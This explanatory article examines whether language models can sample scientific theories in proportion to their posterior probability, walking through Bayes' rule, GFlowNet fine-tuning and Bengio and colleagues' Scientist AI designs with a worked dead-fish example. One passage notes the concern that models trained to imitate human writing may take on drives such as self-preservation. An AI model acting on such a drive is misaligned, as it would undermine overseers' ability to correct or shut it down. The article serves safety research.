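# Language models as samplers of scientific hypotheses: can they generate theories for a non-agentic Scientist AI?

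## What does it mean to sample theories in proportion to their probability?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and generates new text by sampling from those probabilities. Given some observations, such as the death of fish in a lake, it can write one explanation on a first run and a different one on a second. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to favor the outputs that earn the highest score, so the model tends to produce only a few explanations. Some researchers instead train models to sample explanations in proportion to their probability given the evidence, so that an explanation with a 60% probability should appear in about 60% of the outputs, and one with a 5% probability in about 5%.

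*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer kind of AI called a "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. One of its two components would sample theories, generating them and weighing them by their probability. Whether a language model could do that job depends first on what the probability of a theory is.

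### Bayes' rule for theories

A theory, or hypothesis, is here a statement or set of statements in ordinary language that would explain some data. Its prior is the probability it has before anyone considers those data. Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. Its posterior is its probability once the data are in, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all theories)

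Dividing by the sum makes the posteriors add up to one. Philosophers call the step from prior to posterior conditionalization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry says that the evidence used must be all of one's new evidence, not a favourable selection from it. The name "likelihood" is confusing, as Easwaran (2011) remarks in *Bayesianism II*. People speak of the likelihood of a hypothesis, but the number is the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, and the likelihoods of rival theories need not add up to any particular total.

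Suppose fish have died in a lake, and most of the dead ones are at the warm, shallow end. The table lists three possible theories, with invented numbers. The last column shows the probability of further deaths next winter under each theory.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Deaths next winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory leak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
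| A heat wave | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| A parasite | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The products sum to 0.21, and dividing each by 0.21 gives the posteriors. The leak was the most probable theory at first, but it no longer is, because the fish would be unlikely to end up where it did if there were a leak.

The forecast for the winter is the average of the three predictions, each weighted by the posterior of its theory: 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.2 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.42. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. It combines the uncertainty within each theory's prediction with the uncertainty about which theory is true.

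### One theory, many theories, or a bare number

A forecaster who reports only the best theory names the heat wave and predicts further deaths with probability 0.2, less than half of what the evidence supports. The heat wave may well be the right explanation, but the forecaster treats a theory with a posterior of 0.57 as certain and so ignores the one theory under which deaths are nearly certain. This error is central to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 case for a Bayesian design. When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training objectives give a learner no reason to spread its belief among them. If only one of those explanations predicts harm, the learner may by accident have settled on another. The error shrinks as evidence accumulates and one theory becomes much more probable than the rest, so the argument is strongest when data are scarce.

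Sampling keeps the alternative theories by drawing them with probabilities 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19 and averaging their predictions, but the result is less precise. With ten draws, the average typically lands within about 0.09 of the true 0.42, and in roughly 7% of such batches the leak does not appear at all. A hundred draws reduce the typical error to about 0.03. Improbable theories are still easy to miss. A theory with a posterior of one in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred draws, which is a problem if it is the one that predicts a disaster.

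The third option is to ask a model directly for the probability of deaths next winter. This is fast, and a good enough network may return exactly the right answer, 0.42, but that number leaves out the theories behind it. They matter if someone then asks about deaths in both of the next two winters. If the winters are independent under each theory, averaging over the theories gives 0.26, whereas squaring 0.42 gives only 0.18, because two bad winters in a row are much more likely if there is a leak. And if the fish do die next winter, the posterior probability of a leak rises from 0.24 to 0.51, which nobody can derive from 0.42 alone. One could also ask the model these further questions directly, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that its answers will be consistent with one another.

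*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Scientist AI that allows both routes. A network called the Predictor can estimate a probability in one step or, more slowly, average over a small set of unobserved statements that a second model, the Explainer, proposes. The slower route may help with a mathematical conjecture, to use the paper's example, because a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess at whether the conjecture is true.

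### Why a language model cannot sample the posterior as it stands

The sum in Bayes' rule has one term for each theory, so when theories are written in ordinary language, it has a term for every text that might be an explanation.

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then draws one and appends it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of twenty tokens, the length of a short sentence.

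This procedure runs in one direction. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with a small story. It begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry, and the task is to supply the middle, for instance that she ate a mouse. Write X for the beginning, Z for the middle and Y for the end. A model can easily continue from X, and it can easily compute the probability of any complete text XZY. What Bayes' rule asks for is the probability of Z given both X and Y:

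p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) ÷ (the sum of p(XZ′Y) over every possible middle Z′)

Computing the numerator takes one pass through the network, but computing the denominator requires a sum over every middle that could be written. Generating Z token by token does not avoid this sum, because choosing even the first word correctly requires the total probability of all the middles that begin with that word and lead to Y. Scientific explanation has the same form. The consequences are known and the explanation is missing, but the model generates the consequences last. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that even computing the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love" requires such a sum.

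No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in general. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) show why by constructing a model whose first tokens are coin flips, read as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the text stops there; otherwise it continues for one more token. The total probability of the texts that stop early therefore equals the fraction of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Anyone able to compute that total for every such model could count the solutions of any logical formula, a #P-hard problem with no known efficient solution. Pachet and Roy use the same construction to show that finding the single most probable text is NP-hard, so reporting only the best explanation doesn't avoid the difficulty. These results concern exact computation in the worst case. Good approximations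 may still exist for the texts people care about, but an approximation has no general guarantee of covering all the valid completions.

A language model prompted to explain a set of observations produces explanations as often as they would appear in text that typically follows such a request. Nothing ensures that these frequencies are proportional to each explanation's prior times its likelihood.

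One can still use the prompted explanations as raw material. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, do this with theories that are computer programs and data that are examples of inputs with their outputs. A program either reproduces an example or fails to, so every likelihood is 1 or 0, and the posterior is the prior restricted to the programs that fit and then rescaled. The sum needed for rescaling still has infinitely many terms, so Chan and Cotterell draw a batch of programs from a language model and weight each one to correct for how likely the model was to produce it. This weighting can't recover programs that the model never produced. Hu and colleagues instead use amortized inference. They train the model once, with a method called GFlowNet fine-tuning, so that it can then draw from the posterior directly, without a new search for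 each question.

### Is the target well defined, does the sampler reach it, and is it right?

A claim that a model "samples theories in proportion to their probability" can be wrong in separate ways, and evidence about one often has no bearing on the others. Bengio and colleagues (2026) distinguish the posterior given a dataset, the network's approximation to that posterior, and the process that generated the data.

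The target may not be as definite as the fish example suggests, because the table lists theories but a language model produces sentences. If the heat-wave theory has twenty equally good wordings and the leak only one, each wording of the heat wave has a posterior of about 0.03, and the most probable single text describes the leak, with 0.24. Sampling works better here than picking the most probable text, because the twenty wordings still add up to 0.57. Someone must still decide which sentences count as the same theory, and whether a theory deserves extra weight for being easy to paraphrase. Chan and Cotterell can merge programs that return the same outputs on a fixed set of test inputs, but English sentences have no such test. The model's probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, treat dependence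 on the order of the variables as a defect of one-pass generation. Their remedy, resampling one variable at a time, settles on a compromise between the model's various conditional probabilities. This compromise is a usable target, but one that people constructed rather than found in the model.

Given a definite target distribution, a trained sampler's accuracy is how closely it matches that target, whether or not the target is right about the world. Hu and colleagues prompted a model of six billion parameters for a random integer between 0 and 100, and the numbers it produced were far from evenly spread. After GFlowNet fine-tuning, they were almost perfectly even. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions coincide, fell from 3.37 to just under 0.0001. Accuracy is easy to check in this case because the target is known to be a uniform distribution.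 The same check isn't possible for theories in ordinary language, because nobody can write down the target distribution.

Hypothesis coverage, one part of sampler accuracy, is the share of posterior probability that belongs to theories the sampler can in practice produce. If a sampler never proposes the leak in the fish example, its hypothesis coverage is 0.76. It then divides its outputs between the heat wave and the parasite and puts the probability of further deaths at about 0.27 instead of 0.42, and nothing in its outputs shows that a theory is missing. A theory absent from the table, such as a toxic alga, has no posterior probability, so omitting it doesn't lower hypothesis coverage. In that case, the fault lies in the set of theories under consideration. Statisticians call it misspecification when no theory in the set, or no likelihood in use, matches the process that produced the data.

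Even when a sampler matches its target exactly, the target can be wrong about the world because of misspecification, thin data or a bad prior. Hu and colleagues state that their training improves inference but leaves the language model's knowledge, including its miscalibration, unchanged. Chan and Cotterell prove that when their procedure stops, the combined posterior probability of the program it returns and that program's equivalents is exactly the probability of being right, provided that the true program was drawn from the prior. But people write real programs to do particular tasks rather than drawing them from the prior, and in Chan and Cotterell's experiments the miscalibration of the language model's prior limited accuracy.

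A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 200 separate claims a probability of 70% each, about 140 should turn out true. Checking this takes many claims, and a few successes prove little about the sampler. For example, if the fish survive the winter, the defective sampler's forecast of 0.27 will have done better than the exact posterior's 0.42.

For quantities, a related measure is interval coverage, which is how often ranges stated to contain the truth with a given probability do contain it. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several small commercial models for ranges that would contain the answer to an estimation problem 99% of the time. On average, the ranges the models gave contained it about 65% of the time. Newer and larger models also fall short. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical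 forecasting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, and its 90% intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time.

Gaps in the two kinds of coverage may have a common cause. Epstein and colleagues conjecture that a model answers as if it were using only part of its own distribution and missing the tails, much as a sampler that misses theories would. But interval coverage is far easier to repair. They raised it to about 99% without changing the models, by widening the ranges by an amount computed from questions with known answers.

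## What would the theory generator do in a Scientist AI?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues published designs for a Scientist AI in February 2025 and July 2026. Both designs include a model that writes candidate explanations. In the first, how often the model writes a theory is used as that theory's probability. In the second, a separate network supplies the probabilities, and the model only selects what that network evaluates. A model that samples theories too inaccurately for the first design might therefore be good enough for the second.

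The 2025 design grew out of research on GFlowNets, which learn to build objects with probability proportional to a given reward. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced them in 2021, and in 2022 Deleu and colleagues used them to sample causal diagrams from a posterior distribution. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit with Yoshua Bengio as scientific director, now develops the Scientist AI.

### The 2025 design: a world model and an inference machine

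The theory generator in the 2025 design is called the world model. It takes a set of observations and samples theories from an approximate posterior. The second component, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. The inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next.

A theory in this design is a piece of a causal model. It consists of statements, each true or false, and a record of which statements are direct causes of which others. For the dead fish, the statements might be "A tank at the factory leaked", "The water contains solvent" and "Fish died", each a cause of the next. Some statements are latent, meaning nobody has observed whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues chose statements over strings of words because one can multiply the probability that each statement is true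 given the earlier ones. The result is the probability of a set of events, whereas a language model computes the probability of a particular wording. Having many paraphrases would therefore not make a theory more probable, as long as the system recognizes them as one statement.

The prior favors short theories. It halves a theory's probability for each additional bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Which language to measure length in remains an open question, and it matters because the same theory can be short in one language and long in another.

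The design has two components because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games generated from those rules. Similarly, the world model would generate as many artificial examples as the available computers allow, and the inference machine would learn from them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to require much less real data than training a network directly on questions and answers.

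It also means that the inference machine inherits the world model's mistakes. In the fish example, if half of the sampled theories, instead of 24%, described a leak, the artificial examples would teach the inference machine to put the probability of further deaths at about 0.59 instead of 0.42. Generating more examples would not help, because they would come from the same skewed distribution. So in this design, the generator has to produce plausible theories and sample them at the right frequencies.

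The theory generator also depends on the inference machine. To weigh a theory, the world model needs the theory's likelihood, which usually requires summing over details that affect the data but that the theory leaves out. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate this sum. They expect the estimate to be too low when a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, which lowers the theory's posterior. They consider this effect useful. The equations of quantum physics, for example, apply to large molecules in principle, but solving them would take too much computation, so the system would come to rely on the approximations of chemistry, which take less. However, the effect also means that the distribution the generator learns depends on how capable the inference machine is, and a true theory could end up with a lower posterior than a false one because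 it is harder to compute with.

The sampled theories would also help choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system proposes an experiment, samples a theory, and then samples the result the experiment would have if that theory were true. Many such triples train a network to estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. A further GFlowNet then learns to propose informative experiments more often, and people carry them out. In the lake example, testing the water for solvent would be informative because the leak theory predicts a different result from the heat wave and parasite theories. But if the generator never writes the leak theory, the network would rate the test as uninformative because the remaining theories agree on its result, even though the test could reveal that a theory is missing.

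The case that this would work is partly mathematical. The proposed training objective reaches its minimum only when the sampler matches the posterior exactly, so more computation should bring the sampler closer. The practical evidence is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on theories from particular domains, with descriptions short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models, and that whether the methods scale further "remains to be shown". A Scientist AI is also meant to cover far more subject matter than those trials did. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, notes that the proposal does not explicitly define the scope of the world model, though he believes it is meant to include people's social and mental lives. A guardrail that judges whether an action is harmful would need theories about those too.

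### Two plans, one of which starts from a language model

Bengio and colleagues set out a short-term and a long-term plan, because dangerous AI agents might arrive before the full design is ready.

The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. The fine-tuned model would serve as a guardrail that checks a request or proposed action in advance, estimating bounds on the worst that could follow. Language models are a natural starting point because people often write about causes and justifications, so the training text contains many explanations. Bengio and colleagues also propose that, while answering a question, the system use a GFlowNet objective to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer. They liken this to the fine-tuning that Hu and colleagues applied to language models.

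The long-term plan is to train a new model from scratch on the full Bayesian objective. This would avoid the tendency of today's frontier models to imitate people, as well as the effects of their reinforcement learning. Experiments with fine-tuned language models therefore test the short-term plan directly. They show that a sampling objective can work on text, but they can't show that a model trained from scratch would learn to write good theories.

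### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

A network that learns from human writing learns what people say, and people are often mistaken or dishonest. The 2025 proposal already included a response to this problem, which is to have the system record that someone wrote a sentence X and treat the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing, alongside others such as the author's intentions.

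In the 2026 design, this becomes the first stage of the system, called contextualization. It converts every source into statements that are either true or false and labels each as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a source said something, with details such as the venue and date. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is true if he did. Bengio and colleagues also give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025. The acceleration itself would be a hypothesis, which should receive a negligible probability because it conflicts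 with most of the other data.

With contextualization, nearly all the training data outside mathematics and the formal sciences would consist of communication acts, so the system could become good at predicting who says what but get little practice at judging what is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a query involves a communication act that asserts a claim, the system must include the truth of that claim among the latent statements it considers. The network must then give the claim a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the claim helps to explain the recorded data.

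The argument for expecting the resulting number to track the truth, and not merely what people tend to believe, is that facts make explanations simpler. If a compound really has a certain property, that one fact explains laboratory measurements, textbook passages and their translations, whereas a theory without it has to explain each of them separately. Facts also constrain one another, whereas people can make claims that contradict each other.

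This argument is convincing where measurements bear on a claim, but weaker where the only evidence is what people say, because a popular mistake can also explain why many sources agree. Information about the sources helps the system learn which are reliable, but it may not be enough if the mistake is common among reliable sources too. Bengio and colleagues present the dominance of factual explanations as an assumption to test, and say the system should express uncertainty or abstain when the evidence for what a statement means is weak.

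Bengio and colleagues also conclude that the network that assigns probabilities should not start from a pretrained language model. Such a model has learned from raw text, which doesn't separate claims from facts. The probability it gives to "The tank leaked" may reflect how often people write such things, and later training on contextualized data might not fully correct this. They also worry that a model trained to imitate human writing may imitate human drives, such as self-preservation.

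Starting afresh means giving up the knowledge and fluency of existing models, but Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualized data lose none of the information in ordinary text. One could even recover next-word prediction from them by asking for the probability that a passage's continuation begins with a given word. This doesn't show that a network could learn the information efficiently, and they say they have not verified this by experiment. They do see a research use for pretrained models, since fine-tuning one on contextualized data could provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

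### One question, from source to answer

The 2026 design divides the work of the old world model and inference machine between the Predictor and the Explainer. The Explainer proposes latent statements for the Predictor to judge, and may also propose the order in which to evaluate them. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

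Suppose someone asks how likely it is that more fish will die in the lake next winter. The available sources are a temperature log, a count of the dead fish, a newspaper report that a tank at the factory leaked, and a company statement denying the leak. The numbers below are again invented.

Contextualization records the log and the count as factual observations. It records the report and the denial as communication acts, so neither "The tank leaked" nor its opposite enters the data as a fact. These four records form the query's context, and the statement in question is "More fish will die in the lake next winter."

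The Explainer then proposes latent statements. Two of the records contain claims about a leak, so the rule requires the Explainer to include "A tank at the factory leaked". It might also propose that a heat wave or a parasite killed the fish.

The Predictor gives each statement a probability. On the fish evidence alone, the leak has a probability of 0.24. Suppose the newspaper would print its report with probability 0.6 if the tank had leaked and 0.1 if it had not. Suppose also that the company would issue its denial with probability 0.8 if the tank had leaked and 0.9 if it had not. Bayes' rule then compares two products:

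leak: 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.115

no leak: 0.76 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.068

The leak's share of the total is about 0.63. Almost all of the change comes from the newspaper, since the company would probably have denied a leak either way. The Predictor would return a number in one pass through the network, without carrying out this calculation explicitly, and an accurate Predictor would return about 0.63.

The system makes a forecast by drawing a truth value for each proposed statement according to the Predictor's probabilities, so the leak is true in about 63% of the draws. The Predictor then estimates the probability of further deaths in each case. This is 0.9 with a leak and about 0.28 without one, which averages over the heat wave and the parasite. The forecast is the average across all draws, about 0.67.

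Finally, a layer of ordinary code uses the Predictor to check whether releasing the answer would raise the probability of some specified harm too much, and withholds the answer if so. An answer about fish would presumably pass. The user could then see the probability of 0.67 and the statements it is based on, and could ask about any of them.

Bengio and colleagues expect that if the system skips the Explainer and uses the Predictor's direct estimate, its answer will be less coherent, and less reliable on questions unlike those in training.

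### What the generator has to get right

The new division of labor changes which errors matter. Before anyone has reported a leak, a generator in the 2025 design that never writes the leak theory lowers the forecast from 0.42 to about 0.27.

In the 2026 design, suppose the Explainer overlooks the leak and proposes only the statement "A heat wave killed the fish". The system considers both the case in which this is true and the case in which it is false. If it is true, which has a probability of 0.57, the chance of further deaths is 0.2. If it is false, the leak becomes the most probable cause, and an accurate Predictor puts the chance of further deaths at about 0.72. The forecast is

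0.57 × 0.2 + 0.43 × 0.72 ≈ 0.42,

which is correct even though nobody mentioned a leak. This follows from the law of total probability: averaging over a statement and its negation gives back the original probability, whichever statement one chooses. For the same reason, proposing the leak in every draw would not make it any more probable. With an accurate Predictor, the Explainer's frequencies do not affect the answer at all.

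But an accurate Predictor wouldn't need an Explainer, because it could return 0.42 immediately. The Explainer is useful where the Predictor's direct estimates are poor, and in those cases the Explainer's omissions do matter. For example, an imperfect Predictor asked about the winter in the case without a heat wave might miss the connection with a leak and return 0.4 instead of 0.72. The forecast would then fall to about 0.29, nearly as low as in the older design. If the Explainer had included the leak, the Predictor would have had two easier questions to answer: how probable a leak is, and what a leak would do to the fish.

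Omissions during training may do more lasting damage. Training adjusts the probability the Predictor gives an unobserved statement only when the Explainer proposes that statement. If the Explainer never proposes leaks, the Predictor has to judge them by generalizing from other statements. The Predictor then offers less protection against a poor Explainer, because the same gap may affect both.

False proposals are less of a problem, so the Explainer can be imaginative as long as the Predictor is accurate. If the Explainer proposes that a meteorite killed the fish, the Predictor can give that a tiny probability, and the main downside is wasted computation. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes this arrangement as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator".

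Hypothesis coverage is therefore a less complete measure of an Explainer than of the 2025 world model. An Explainer's statement matters if it would change the answer. An explanation with a posterior of 1% adds little to coverage, but it can matter a great deal if it predicts a disaster that the other explanations rule out. An Explainer that proposes statements in exact proportion to their probability would usually leave it out. A guardrail might work better if the Explainer proposed dangerous possibilities more often than their probability warrants and the Predictor then weighed them.

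The rule about communicated claims prevents some omissions, since the Explainer must consider a leak once a newspaper has reported one. It does not help the Explainer find explanations that nobody has proposed, and finding those is much of what scientists would want from a theory generator.

### What remains unspecified and untested

The 2026 design mostly sets requirements without specifying how to meet them. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but provide no completed algorithm. They require a training objective for the Predictor whose only minimum is the posterior, but do not commit to a particular one. They define the Explainer by what it produces and refer to an objective it shares with the Predictor, but the definition does not specify how the Explainer would be rewarded for a good proposal. It could be trained to sample statements in proportion to their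 posterior, as a GFlowNet could, or rewarded for statements that most improve the Predictor's answers. These two approaches could produce quite different Explainers.

It is also unclear whether the Explainer could be a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues state the prohibition for the Predictor, and their reason, that the meaning of factual statements must come from contextualized data, applies most clearly to the network that assigns probabilities. But they sometimes use "Predictor" for the whole system, including the Explainer, in which case the prohibition would cover both. An Explainer based on a language model would bring knowledge of a huge number of explanations, and the Predictor could reject the bad ones. However, it might also systematically leave out certain explanations, such as those that people rarely write down, and the Predictor could not restore them.

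The claims about accuracy are also conditional. Bengio and colleagues prove that answers far more confident than the posterior become rare as training continues, assuming that the trained Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people will actually ask. They give no figure for how rare such answers are after any finite amount of training. They list approximating the posterior efficiently, with calibrated uncertainty, as a problem for future work. A separate argument, with its own assumptions, bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

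Some of the assumptions could be tested fairly soon. Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the Explainer's proposals and checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when a statement is reworded or translated. They also suggest asking pairs of otherwise identical questions, one about whether a claim is true and the other about whether someone made it. If the two answers always moved together, even for claims that many people repeat and measurements contradict, the separation between "X" and "someone claimed X" would have failed.

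Published results from such tests are hard to find. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the July paper, mentions proposed experiments but no findings. LawZero's list of research includes one experimental study, on whether existing language models can detect noise added to their internal activations, but no trained Predictor or Explainer. The list is incomplete, since it omits the July paper. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it called essential to training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

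## How does GFlowNet fine-tuning train a language model to sample from a posterior?

Bengio and colleagues liken part of their short-term plan to a method that Hu and colleagues released in 2023. The method uses two copies of one pretrained language model. One stays fixed and scores possible explanations. The other, called the policy, learns to write each explanation with probability proportional to its score.

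### The target and the reward

In Hu and colleagues' notation, X is a cause or a question, Y is its effect or answer, and Z is the text that connects them. The policy should sample Z from the posterior p(Z | X, Y). The numerator of that posterior, p(XZY), serves as the reward. It has three factors:

p(XZY) = p(X) × p(Z | X) × p(Y | XZ)

The first factor is the same for every Z, so it doesn't affect the proportions. The second is the prior, which is the probability that the fixed model writes Z after X. The third is the likelihood, which is the probability that it writes Y after X and Z. The same language model supplies both, so errors in either carry over into the target.

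Suppose a story starts with "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. With invented numbers, say the model follows the first sentence with "She ate a mouse" with probability 0.002 and "She fell asleep" with probability 0.004. It gives the ending a probability of 0.01 after the mouse sentence and 0.001 after the sleep sentence. Multiplying each sentence's probability by that of the ending gives 0.00002 for the mouse and 0.000004 for sleep. A sampler from the posterior would therefore choose the mouse sentence five times as often as the sleep sentence, whereas a model that simply continues the story would choose it half as often.

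The policy's input depends on the task. To fill in the middle of a story, it receives both X and Y, just as a scientist explaining an observation already knows what happened. To answer a question, it receives only X, because the answer is unknown at test time. The reward during training still depends on the correct answer, so the policy learns what kind of reasoning leads to correct answers and can write similar reasoning for new questions. To make a prediction, one samples several Zs, has a language model answer after each, and combines the answers.

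A policy that receives only X starts out sampling from the prior, because it is a copy of the model that defines the prior. Training has to make it sample from the posterior instead. Hu and colleagues do this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one experiment, they added 80 million trainable weights to a model with 1.5 billion.

The limitations Hu and colleagues list in their conference slides include that training is slower than ordinary supervised fine-tuning and that each model handles only one task. A theory generator for all of science would need a single policy that works across many subjects.

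### A loss that avoids the sum

The training method relies on a property that any exactly proportional sampler has. Suppose the policy has written a partial text s. It could stop there, or it could add more tokens to produce a longer text t and then stop. The probabilities of these two outcomes must have the same ratio as the rewards of the two finished texts. Writing q for the policy's probabilities and R for the reward:

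q(stop | s) ÷ [q(rest of t | s) × q(stop | t)] = R(s) ÷ R(t)

One can compute everything in this equation. The left side comes from the policy and the right side from the fixed model, which scores a partial explanation by placing Y directly after it. The loss measures how far the two sides are apart. For each sampled text, it takes every pair of a shorter partial text s and a longer one t, and adds up

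[log R(s) + log q(rest of t | s) + log q(stop | t) − log R(t) − log q(stop | s)]²

If the loss is zero for every possible text, the policy samples in proportion to reward. This is because, when s is the empty text, the equation makes the probability of writing any text t and then stopping equal to R(t) multiplied by a factor that is the same for every t, q(stop | empty) ÷ R(empty).

Consider a language with only three permitted texts: the empty text, "a" and "b", with rewards 1, 3 and 1. The rewards sum to 5, so the policy should stop at once with probability 0.2, write "a" with probability 0.6 and write "b" with probability 0.2. After one letter it must stop, so the probability of stopping there is 1. For "a", the squared quantity is

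log [(1 × 0.6 × 1) ÷ (3 × 0.2)] = log 1 = 0

and for "b" it is

log [(1 × 0.2 × 1) ÷ (1 × 0.2)] = log 1 = 0

The total of 5 appears in neither calculation, although it determines the right answer. The next table compares this policy with two others.

| Policy | Stops at once | Writes "a" | Writes "b" | Loss on "a" | Loss on "b" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.67 |
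| Proportional | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Mostly "a" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.21 | 0 | 2.80 |

The policy that mostly writes "a" has the highest average reward and also the highest loss. Training for reward alone would push the probability of "a" toward 1, while minimizing this loss would bring it back to 0.6.

The loss is a modified form of subtrajectory balance, which Madan and colleagues introduced in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022). In the original form, the network also estimates a "flow" for each partial object, which is the total reward of everything that could still be built from it. For text, this is the total reward of all the ways a sentence might continue. In a perfectly trained policy, the flow of a partial text equals the text's reward divided by the policy's probability of stopping there, so Hu and colleagues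 use that ratio instead of estimating the flow separately.

Comparing partial texts gives the policy a lot of feedback from each sample, because an explanation of 25 tokens contains up to 325 pairs of them. However, every comparison uses the stopping probabilities. In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) found that these probabilities can drift badly during training, even in a model with 32 billion parameters.

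### Which texts the policy learns from

Supervised fine-tuning could also teach a model to match a posterior, but it requires samples from that posterior, and getting those samples is the original problem. GFlowNet fine-tuning can use training texts from any source that has some chance of producing every text, because a flexible enough policy can bring the loss to zero on all texts at once.

Hu and colleagues mix training texts from three sources. The first is the current policy. The second is the same policy sampled at temperatures between 0.5 and 2. Temperatures above 1 make its choice of tokens more even, which brings in texts it would otherwise rarely write, while temperatures below 1 make its choice more predictable. The third is a replay buffer, a small store of earlier texts from which the policy can learn again. In the classification experiment, the buffer discards low-reward texts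 as better ones arrive.

Hu and colleagues also put useful texts into the buffer before training. For arithmetic, these were 50 worked solutions. For classifying movie reviews, they were reasons the language model had written after being given the right label. Without the worked solutions, accuracy on arithmetic problems with three numbers was 22.6% instead of 95.2%. They suggest that finding good reasoning from scratch was too hard for the policy.

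In theory, the choice of training texts changes only how quickly the policy learns, but with limited training it also affects what is learned. If an explanation never appears in the training texts, the loss never compares it with the others, and its probability depends on how the network generalizes from similar texts. An unusual theory could therefore have a high reward and still hardly ever appear in the policy's output. Hu and colleagues describe exploration as an open problem, especially for explanations more complex than theirs.

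### Why maximizing reward does not correct a skew

The random-number experiment shows the difference between matching a distribution and maximizing a reward. Before training, the model was about as far from the uniform distribution as a model that sampled evenly from only three or four of the 101 numbers. After GFlowNet fine-tuning, a tiny divergence remained. If Hu and colleagues calculated it from the 512,000 draws they plot, the trained model was indistinguishable from a perfect sampler, which would show about the same divergence because some numbers come up slightly more often by chance.

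They also trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, rewarding every valid number equally. The model learned to write valid numbers but still strongly favored some of them, as one should expect, because a model that always writes 7 gets the same reward as one that spreads its choices evenly.

The skew can even get worse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes in an idealized version of reward maximization. Each outcome gets a push equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model writes 7 with probability 0.4, 58 with probability 0.1, and something other than a number the rest of the time. Numbers earn a reward of 1 and everything else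 earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the reward for either number exceeds it by 0.5. The push is 0.2 for 7 and 0.05 for 58, and the four-to-one ratio between their probabilities grows.

Reward maximization does nothing to even out the probabilities of the numbers. Sinha and colleagues go further, concluding that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their formula doesn't quite support this. If every output is already a valid number, every reward equals the average, so the updates are zero and the existing skew remains. Random variation in the training samples could still upset that balance.

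Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show, the best policy under such a penalty gives each text a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If all valid numbers earn the same reward, the second factor is the same for all of them, and the best policy keeps the original skew exactly.

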